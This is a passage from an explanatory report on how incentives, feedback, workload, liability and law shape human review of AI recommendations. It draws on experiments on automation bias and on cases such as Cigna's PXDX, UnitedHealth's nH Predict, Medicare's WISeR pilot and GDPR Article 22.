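The fall in acceptance is much too large to be chance, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. Holstein and colleagues report overall differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation as highly significant. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, differences that small would not be significant, and neither would the seven-point gain, which is a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment therefore shows that a bonus can make people less likely to accept the AI's answers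 outright, but not that it improves their decisions.

### Paying for right answers

A bonus for accuracy gives reviewers no reason to disguise their agreement with the AI. But it had no meaningful effect in the largest single experiment, the labelling experiment with 2,784 people mentioned earlier (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, *Bias in the Loop*, 2025). Participants read tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure attributed to an AI was right. The researchers had written the supposed AI figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

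Everyone earned £1.95, and half of the participants also read that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75. The offer led participants to make slightly more corrections, including mistaken ones, and did not improve accuracy. The incentive was weak, since someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, less than a penny for each of the ten tables, and many may have thought they couldn't reach the top 10%.

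A larger bonus might not have helped much either. Participants caught 82% of slips in the AI's figures, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Someone who doesn't understand the rules can't find those errors just by trying harder. Beck and colleagues also suspect that most participants were already doing their best.

Money had a clearer effect when people were rewarded or penalised for each answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some could see advice from a language model that the researchers had chosen because it got nearly all of these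 questions wrong. In three of the experiments, with 2,508 people, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

With AI advice available, these stakes raised the share of right answers from 7–11% to 14–17%, still far below the 27–33% that people got right without the AI. When people could choose whether to see the advice, they also asked for it less often with money at stake, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But the stakes did little to make people admit they didn't know an answer. In one experiment, people with money at stake declined to answer 41% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 8% when they had one.

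Those participants' confidence lost them money. Going by the published averages, a person with the AI and money at stake in that experiment would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for a person without the AI. A loss of 36 cents is large next to their basic pay of 30 pence. The published procedure includes no feedback, so they probably didn't know they were losing money.

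The AI in Marcoccia's study was almost always wrong, so anyone who trusted it less would have scored better. The results can't show whether the stakes helped people recognise bad advice or just made them suspicious of all advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested both good and bad advice. They gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, along with an optional AI assistant that they had set up to answer about half of the puzzles incorrectly.

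In their third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among participants who consulted the assistant, those given the money and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without them. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious of all advice.

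If every rejection of a wrong answer counts as a correction, the group without incentives would reduce errors only if the assistant were wrong more than about 38% of the time. With money and feedback, that threshold falls to about 16%, which is still far above the error rate of a good AI. People with the incentives still followed more than half of the wrong advice. When the assistant was set to give wrong answers, they solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% when they had no assistant.

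Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The feedback may have mattered at least as much as the money, because it showed people that the assistant made mistakes and that a plausible answer could easily fool them.

### The effort of making a correction

Deployers can also change how much work an override takes. In Beck's experiment, half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The extra step made people accept more wrong figures but reject fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

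So the extra step discouraged both good overrides and harmful ones, and the two effects roughly balanced. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. If an AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same changes in behaviour would leave fewer errors overall. A deployer might therefore reasonably make reviewers explain each override of an accurate AI. The requirement would still deter some corrections, though, and that harm may outweigh the benefit if a missed error means that a patient goes without treatment.

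Time limits also make checking harder. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. When they consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one only 6% of the time. The rate was about 12 percentage points higher without a time limit or incentives.

### A better AI for the same pay

Dell'Acqua kept the pay scheme the same and varied the AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform at their own hourly rates, which averaged about $40, and offered each a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 applications for a software job and decided which applicants to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were correct.

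The recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases, and they were told which. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main results use the other 32. The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| AI's own accuracy | Time per application | Right interview decisions |
|---|---|---|
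| No AI | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| More than 99% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, which fits the prediction that people put in less effort when the AI is better. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those without AI, so the clearer effect is that the weaker AI slowed people down. The number of sections recruiters opened in each application did not differ reliably, which suggests that those with the weaker AI spent the extra time thinking about what they had read.

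Dell'Acqua also concludes that recruiters judged applicants more accurately with the weaker AI, but the evidence is thin. Their interview decisions were only one percentage point better, a difference well within chance. His conclusion rests on a second measure, a 1-to-10 score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

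Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, criticises the reliance on this second measure. He understood it to be the main one in the plan Dell'Acqua registered before the experiment, but couldn't check because the plan was not public. Dell'Acqua writes that he registered both measures. Even so, an employer probably cares more about whether the recruiter interviews the right people than about how sure she feels.

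Collins also points out that recruiters saw the better AI described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". He suspects that this wording influenced them more than the percentages did. If so, a deployer might keep staff alert by describing a good AI more modestly. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to.

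His most important objection is that the recruiters did worse than the AI would have done alone. The better AI would have made the right decision about 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it did so only 74% of the time. The gap was even wider for recruiters with the nearly perfect AI. They knew it was right more than 99% of the time and had a bonus at stake, but still got about 15% of their decisions wrong. Nearly all of those mistakes must have come from overriding the AI when it was right. More effort would not obviously have helped these recruiters, who needed to trust the AI more.

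### Answering for the decision

Few clinicians or benefits officers earn a bonus for each right decision, but many may have to justify their decisions to someone. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether such accountability reduces automation bias in students flying a simulated aircraft. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer problems that the automation had not announced and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Those who had to answer for something else, such as how quickly they responded, did not improve in the same way.

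A reviewer who has to answer for her speed has a reason to accept the AI's recommendation and move on, so a manager who asks a clinician only how many files she has closed may make her review worse. Marcoccia and colleagues see a parallel with their own experiments, in which people relied less on the AI when money depended on accuracy. But they did not record whether people checked the advice, so we can't tell from their results whether the stakes made anyone more vigilant.

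Accountability had less effect on professionals. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits on simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots checked the automation more often and made fewer errors if they said they already felt accountable for their performance and their use of it. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had also emphasised whether people saw themselves as accountable.

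Perhaps a researcher's instruction in a simulator adds little because professionals already feel responsible. A pilot's licence and life normally depend on her flying. But the link between feeling accountable and checking does not show that one causes the other, since careful pilots may be more likely to do both. An employer can require reviewers to answer for their decisions, but announcing a policy may not make them feel accountable.

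These experiments are old and studied cockpit automation, and their findings may not apply to reviewers who read a language model's fluent explanations. Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that much of the research on accountability has looked at how people deal with one another, and less of it at how they work with machines.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that involved money differed in several ways at once:

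| Experiment | Money at stake | Feedback | Work needed to override | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | 3 or 6 pence extra per right answer reached independently | None reported | Choose among 16 categories against the clock | Online workers |
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the top 10% | None reported | Mark the figure as wrong, and in one group enter the right one | Online workers |
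| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | None reported | Think of another answer, or decline | Online workers |
| Shaw and Nave | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer | After each answer | Solve the puzzle | Online workers |
| Dell'Acqua | Up to $20 for accuracy, offered to everyone | First 12 of 44 applications | Reassess the application | Professional recruiters |

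How the money was paid seems to matter, since it had an effect when it depended on each answer but not when it was a prize for finishing in the top tenth. Feedback is another likely reason the results differed, because people distinguished good advice from bad most clearly in the experiment that gave them feedback after every answer. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations may help only when people learn how their decisions turned out. But the experiments are few and differ in many ways, so these are only reasonable guesses.

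The pattern may depend on whether extra effort could produce the right answer. Many people can solve a trick puzzle if they stop to think, but few can work out the rules of emissions reporting that way. The work needed to override explains the pattern less well. To override, Holstein's participants had to move to another screen and lose time, yet they changed their behaviour the most, because the bonus rewarded that step.

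In Beck's experiment, people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than the bonus did. Those who disliked AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But Beck's sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and they did better overall on a task where most of the figures were wrong. They might do worse with an accurate AI, so these results don't mean that a deployer should hire sceptics.

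The wider literature doesn't settle the matter. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of online workers making decisions with AI. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed what effect incentives may have had. One found that rewards affected overreliance, and another that the size of the stake made no difference to people's trust in the AI. Researchers usually didn't explain how they chose the amounts, and many used bonuses to make an experiment feel more like real work without testing whether this succeeded.

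### From online workers to salaried experts

Some of the payments in these experiments were not small for the time involved, though they look trivial next to a doctor's salary. Holstein's participants could earn up to £1.80 in five minutes, or £21.60 an hour. So when such a bonus fails to improve accuracy, the amount may not be the reason. These experiments can show how people respond to a payment rule, including how they exploit it. A salaried expert might well find the same loopholes if her employer paid her for independent answers.

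Experiments on online workers are a poor guide to how strongly an expert would respond to a bonus. An online worker has little to lose beyond the payment and perhaps her rating on the website. A clinician may also care about the patient, her colleagues' respect and her licence, so a bonus would be a smaller part of her reasons for checking. She also knows more, so extra effort is more likely to lead her to the right answer. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were the most similar to such professionals, but he offered all of them the same bonus, so his experiment can't show what effect the bonus had.

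The AIs in most of these experiments were also wrong unusually often, which should make pay more effective. None of the experiments tested whether a bonus can keep people attentive when errors are rare, which is the hardest case according to the models in the last section.

The sessions were also short. A bonus that holds someone's attention for five minutes or an hour may lose its effect over months of similar files, or staff may learn better ways to exploit it. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would be hard to introduce in jobs with a fixed salary. Many of the clinicians and officials who review AI recommendations have such jobs.

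## How employers, contracts and liability shape review at work

A salaried reviewer seldom earns a bonus for a right decision, but her employer decides how many files she gets, how much she must write when she disagrees with the software, and which figures her manager reads each month. The employer may also gain when she agrees with the software. When the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 27% chose misaligned incentives, second only to automation bias at 34%, according to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*.

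Health insurance offers some of the best-documented examples, because reporters and litigants have obtained insurers' internal records.

### Bulk refusals at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, adopted a system called PXDX more than a decade ago to handle certain claims in bulk. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023, drawing on internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each diagnosis. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software passes it to a company doctor, who can deny it in a batch with an electronic signature, without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

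Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and a doctor signed each of these refusals.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor checked the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. In a presentation, the company estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so if each review had cost a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money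 by refusing the claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors reject claims without examining them, and that no patient loses care, because the reviews happen after treatment. It later complained that the article accused it of giving doctors incentives to refuse claims. ProPublica replied that the article made no such accusation. But the records show that the doctors got a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Even without a bonus for refusing claims, a doctor has an incentive to sign the refusals if her employer counts her cases and signing is the quickest way to clear them.

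Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built Cigna's system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that the company had a right to refuse, and pointed out that patients can appeal. But Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Most patients with a bill of that size would probably have given up and paid.

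Two Cigna members have since sued, according to The Hospitalist, alleging that Cigna's PXDX system breaks California's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna describes the system differently.

### The dispute over nH Predict

In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, patients and the estates of patients who died allege that the company let a program called nH Predict, instead of doctors, decide when to stop paying for care. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, and uses nH Predict to estimate how long someone will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on the records of similar patients.

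InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises a report by the health news site STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, staff would have almost no room to act on what they saw at the bedside.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians. According to the memorandum, only these physicians can refuse care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's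 health services arm, gave a similar account in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* and called the tool a guide to the help a patient may need.

On this account, a coordinator can extend a patient's stay herself but needs a doctor to end it. That extra step should favour the patient, unless the coordinator's targets encourage ending stays. The memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. The forecast can therefore affect how soon a case comes up for possible refusal, even if no doctor looks at it.

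A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise doesn't show that the tool caused the refusals or that they were wrong. No court has yet decided whether the company used nH Predict to refuse care, as the plaintiffs allege. The judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract-based claims to proceed because the plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

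The plaintiffs may soon learn more about what the reviewers had to gain or lose. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who make these recommendations (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). In her view, any changes to their incentives after the tool was introduced were directly relevant. She also ordered the company to produce its internal AI review board's documents on nH Predict.

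As of early December 2026, the plaintiffs have until December 31 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case is expected to be ready for trial around December 2027 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

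### What WISeR pays for

WISeR, the Medicare pilot that pays technology companies to review requests, uses a public formula that gives them a financial interest in refusing. According to CMS's guide, a company earns 25% of what Medicare typically spends on a procedure in that area each time a refusal stands. CMS first deducts a percentage for claims that Medicare was already refusing before the pilot. If the typical spending is $4,000 and the deduction is 10%, the company earns a quarter of $3,600, or $900.

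| What happens to the request | What the company earns in this example |
|---|---|
| The company approves it | Nothing |
| The company refuses it and the surgeon gives up | $900 |
| The company refuses it, then approves a resubmission within 120 days | Nothing, and it bears the cost of the second review |
| The company refuses it and Medicare pays after an appeal | Nothing, and CMS takes back any fee already paid |

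A poor quality score reduces the fee by at most 10%, or $90 here. If a company's decisions are inaccurate, CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove the company from the pilot.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules reward getting the decision right the first time, because a company can earn only one fee per patient for each procedure and must pay for every further review. Refusing a good request does cost the company more if the surgeon keeps resubmitting it. But if the surgeon gives up, a wrong refusal earns the company as much as a right one. If the refusal is reversed on appeal, the company loses the fee but pays no penalty. If one wrong refusal in five were reversed, the company would earn an average of $720 per wrong refusal, before the cost of the reviews. CMS would have to fine it more than $3,600 for each reversal to make wrong refusals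 unprofitable on average, unless audits caught the others. CMS says it will audit the companies regularly, so the incentive to refuse wrongly depends heavily on how many refusals it checks and what it does about the wrong ones.

Requiring a clinician's review provides some protection in itself, because a company can approve a request automatically but must pay a clinician to confirm a refusal. If the review costs $100, though, the company still keeps $800 of the fee by refusing. The requirement therefore deters refusals mainly where the procedure is cheap.

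A CMS spokesman told KFF Health News that the companies "are prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates". Their income still rises with the number of denials that stand. A clinician on a fixed salary may receive none of that money, but the managers who set her caseload depend on it. Medicare's regular regional contractors don't have this incentive because, as Hanson reports, Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews.

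CMS is waiving review for surgeons and other providers who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved. This safeguard could also help the clinician concentrate. These providers' requests are mostly sound, so removing them raises the share of doubtful requests in the queue, and people find problems hardest to spot when they are rare.

Doctors describe refusals that a careful reader of the file should have stopped. In KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), a radiologist in Oklahoma says he documented four times that a patient had no numbness, then received a refusal that cited numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested an injection in the neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Some doctors suspect the AI made things up. The head of Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma's requests, said he hadn't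 heard of any such errors and that 88% of requests with supporting clinical data are approved immediately. If the doctors' accounts are right, a clinician confirmed each refusal, but an outsider can't tell whether the clinician misread the file, never opened it or trusted a faulty summary.

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So more than half of the requests that weren't approved at first were approved later. Some of them were probably approved because the doctor supplied a missing document, so this isn't a count of wrong refusals.

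The pilot has reduced treatment. In its first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% compared with other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to a study by Neprash and Barnett reported in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. The study can't show whether patients needed the care they went without, according to University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The drop therefore doesn't show how well the reviewers are judging cases, because the companies and CMS would see the same savings from wrong refusals as from right ones.

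Records that EFF obtained in its lawsuit are more critical. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the first thousand pages show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) introduced a second batch in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. It included CMS's warning letters to the companies. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Many of the complaints were about lateness. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters. Genzeon accepted full responsibility, while Zyter blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review. CMS could find these failures by counting letters, but someone has to read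 the file to find a wrong refusal.

### Judges, clerks and police officers

Public officials don't usually share in savings, but one visible mistake can seriously damage their careers. A judge may face headlines and a challenger at the next election if she releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, but hardly anyone finds out if she jails someone who would have committed no crime.

A recommendation can change that risk without telling the judge anything new about the defendant. In 2011 Kentucky began recommending release without money bail for defendants whom a risk tool rated low or moderate risk, though judges could still decide otherwise. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation to separate its effect from that of the risk prediction. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased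 lenient decisions by about 40%.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a release went wrong, the judge could say that she had followed the state's advice. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe a judge's fear of blame, but the explanation fits the earlier model of judges who are afraid to defy a recommendation to jail. When the recommendation is to release, the same fear pushes judges toward release. Whether this improves decisions depends on whether the tool or the judge is better at choosing whom to release.

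The protection from blame that a risk score gives judges may also weaken over time. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky's law requiring judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions led to only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Polish job centres had the opposite problem, because staff hardly ever overrode the software. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigned against the system, pointed out that clerks had little time. Critics also thought clerks feared trouble with their supervisors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished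 it in 2019.

A very low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If 5% of the Polish categories were wrong, the clerks corrected at most 12% of the errors, even if every change they made was right. Officers using VioGén, the Spanish domestic-violence system, depart from it in about 5% of cases. If the software was also wrong in 5% of cases, they could in theory have corrected every error. The Polish figure is therefore much stronger evidence of poor review than the Spanish one, although both look like rubber-stamping.

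VioGén lets police officers raise the risk level that the software assigns but not lower it, which should protect victims. But a higher level commits the police to more protection, such as more frequent contact or patrols. An officer at a short-staffed station so has a practical reason to leave a low score unchanged, even though a woman could be killed if the score is wrong.

### Who takes the blame

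The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

The death of the pedestrian in Tempe, described earlier, partly fits this pattern. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, which had made the decisions about staffing and supervision. The driver was partly to blame, because she had been watching a television show. But federal investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to deal with the inattention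 that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one.

A reviewer may also be blamed without feeling responsible. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched videos of ten drone flights and had seven seconds to choose an action each time a drone got into difficulty. An AI left some participants with all six actions and others with four, two or only one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants with one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

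All participants could reject every action on offer, but they did so in fewer than 2% of cases, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. A reviewer who can either accept the recommendation or send the case into a month-long queue may see her options similarly. The experiment measured how responsible people felt in a simulation but didn't measure how carefully they checked, so it can't show whether feeling responsible would have made them more vigilant.

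The threat of a lawsuit can make a reviewer more careful, but only if checking is her best way to avoid being sued. If juries are harder on doctors who depart from an AI's advice, agreeing with it may be safer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had advised standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably if he had accepted the advice than if he had rejected it. When the AI had advised something unusual, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not protect him in the same way.

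Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for radiology in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 US adults to imagine themselves on a jury in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The approximate shares who sided with the patient were:

| What the radiologist missed | No AI | AI missed it too | AI flagged it |
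|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

When a radiologist and the AI both missed a problem, jurors were about as likely to blame the radiologist as when there was no AI. Agreeing with an AI that flagged nothing gave the radiologist little protection, so fear of a lawsuit should still push radiologists to search the whole image. This incentive is useful because experienced readers seem most at risk of being misled when the AI fails to flag a problem.

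Her position is very different when the AI flags something. If she wrongly dismisses the flag, jurors are much more likely to blame her. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary scan or biopsy, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. She can therefore protect herself by following up every flag, even those she believes are false. Fear of liability then gives her a reason to agree with the AI instead of using the skill a human reader is supposed to add.

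Telling mock jurors how often the AI's flags are wrong reduced this pressure in the brain-bleed case, where the share siding with the patient fell from about 73% to 49%. The drop in the lung-cancer case was much smaller and could be due to chance. Participants in both experiments read short descriptions alone, with no lawyers or jury discussion, so real verdicts could differ considerably, and the difference between conditions is more informative than the percentages themselves.

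The rules on damages also affect whether an employer pays for careful review. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer's plan governed by the federal law ERISA. A patient who sues under ERISA over a wrongly refused claim can usually recover the benefit, and perhaps legal fees, but not compensation for harm from going without treatment. This limit has the same weakness as WISeR's rule on appeals, because an insurer that loses mostly pays what it already owed.

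### What an employer could change

An employer could start by giving reviewers protected time, but this is expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours in two months, the full-time work of about 75 doctors, instead of 100 hours. Muney said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. An insurer that can't afford this could pay small claims without review, as Cigna used to, and have its doctors review the refusals that would harm patients more.

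Businesses can easily overlook the time people spend checking an AI's work when they calculate what it saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them. A manager who has promised savings based on the three minutes will be tempted to cut the time for verification. Cutting it would be harder if the business had set the review time before buying the software, though there is little direct evidence on how much time reviewers need or whether they would use it well.

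There is better evidence that protecting people from blame changes what they decide. Judges in Albright's study became more lenient when a recommendation protected them from blame, and mock jurors were less hostile to a radiologist's disagreement with an AI when they knew that it often raised false alarms. An employer could similarly protect reviewers who override an AI by judging each override on what the reviewer knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. It could also publish the AI's error rates internally, so that supervisors don't treat every override as a lapse. If it wants written reasons for overrides, it could ask for equally full reasons for a random sample of acceptances, because otherwise the paperwork makes agreement the easier choice. These protections would still need testing, since they could also encourage bad overrides.

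Keeping reviewers away from savings targets is harder in a company whose income depends on refusals. A ban on bonuses for refusing doesn't cover the manager who sets caseloads or decides whose contract to renew. An insurer could put its reviewers in a separate unit with a fixed budget and withhold savings figures from their supervisors. An agency can pay for reviews at cost, as Medicare does with its regional contractors. Results from WISeR can't show whether paying this way leads to better decisions, because the pilot began requiring advance approval and paying companies a share of the savings at the same time. CMS could find out by paying some of the six companies a fixed amount per review and comparing how many refusals from each group turn out to be wrong.

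That comparison would require an audit of outcomes, because appeal results are misleading. Cigna's Medicare Advantage members appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a congressional letter quoted by ProPublica. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% rate can't be applied to all refusals. Suppose an insurer makes 10,000 refusals and 500 are wrong. If 10% of the patients with wrong refusals appeal, and 2% of the others do, there will be 240 appeals. If the insurer decides them all correctly, 50 will succeed. That success rate of 21% is about four times the actual error rate of 5%, and the 50 reversals reveal only a tenth of the errors.

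A random sample avoids both problems. If the insurer had independent doctors reopen 400 of the 10,000 files, they would find about 20 wrong refusals, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. They should also check a sample of approvals, or reviewers could do well on the audit by approving everything. Leigh Coney, a consultant cited by American Banker, recommends using audits to find the errors that reviewers missed and work out why they got through. He also suggests planting errors and sharing the detection results anonymously with the whole team. These suggestions are untested, but they would at least give reviewers feedback that they rarely get from appeals.

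## What the law counts as a meaningful human decision

Several legal systems give people extra rights when a machine makes a decision about them, and an organisation can avoid the resulting duties by showing that a person made the decision. But a letter refusing knee surgery looks the same whether the clinician who signed it read the whole file or none of it, so courts and regulators need a way to tell a real decision from a formal signature. Their tests mostly concern what the reviewer knows and what she has the power to change, and rarely cover how long she has for each case or what she gains by agreeing with the software.

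### More than a token: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit or an online loan application. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), an organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

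Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 say that human involvement must be more than a token to take a decision outside Article 22. Otherwise, organisations could easily avoid the rule by having someone click to approve each decision. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a system's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The guidelines thus cover three of the five conditions for meaningful review: information, competence and authority. They also treat Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. The European Commission later tried to change that reading, Rijo reports, but Article 22 was still in force in October 2026.

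The Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest recent penalty, fining Uber about €825 million because its software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Since the regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, the fine doesn't show how much human review would have been enough.

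The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question more directly in 2023, in a separate case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the findings. The court considered their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what they were qualified to judge. A deployer that keeps no record of who its reviewers are and what they examined may therefore struggle to prove that a person made the decision.

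### SCHUFA and the score that settles the matter

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the estimates to lenders. A bank turned down a loan applicant, who then asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

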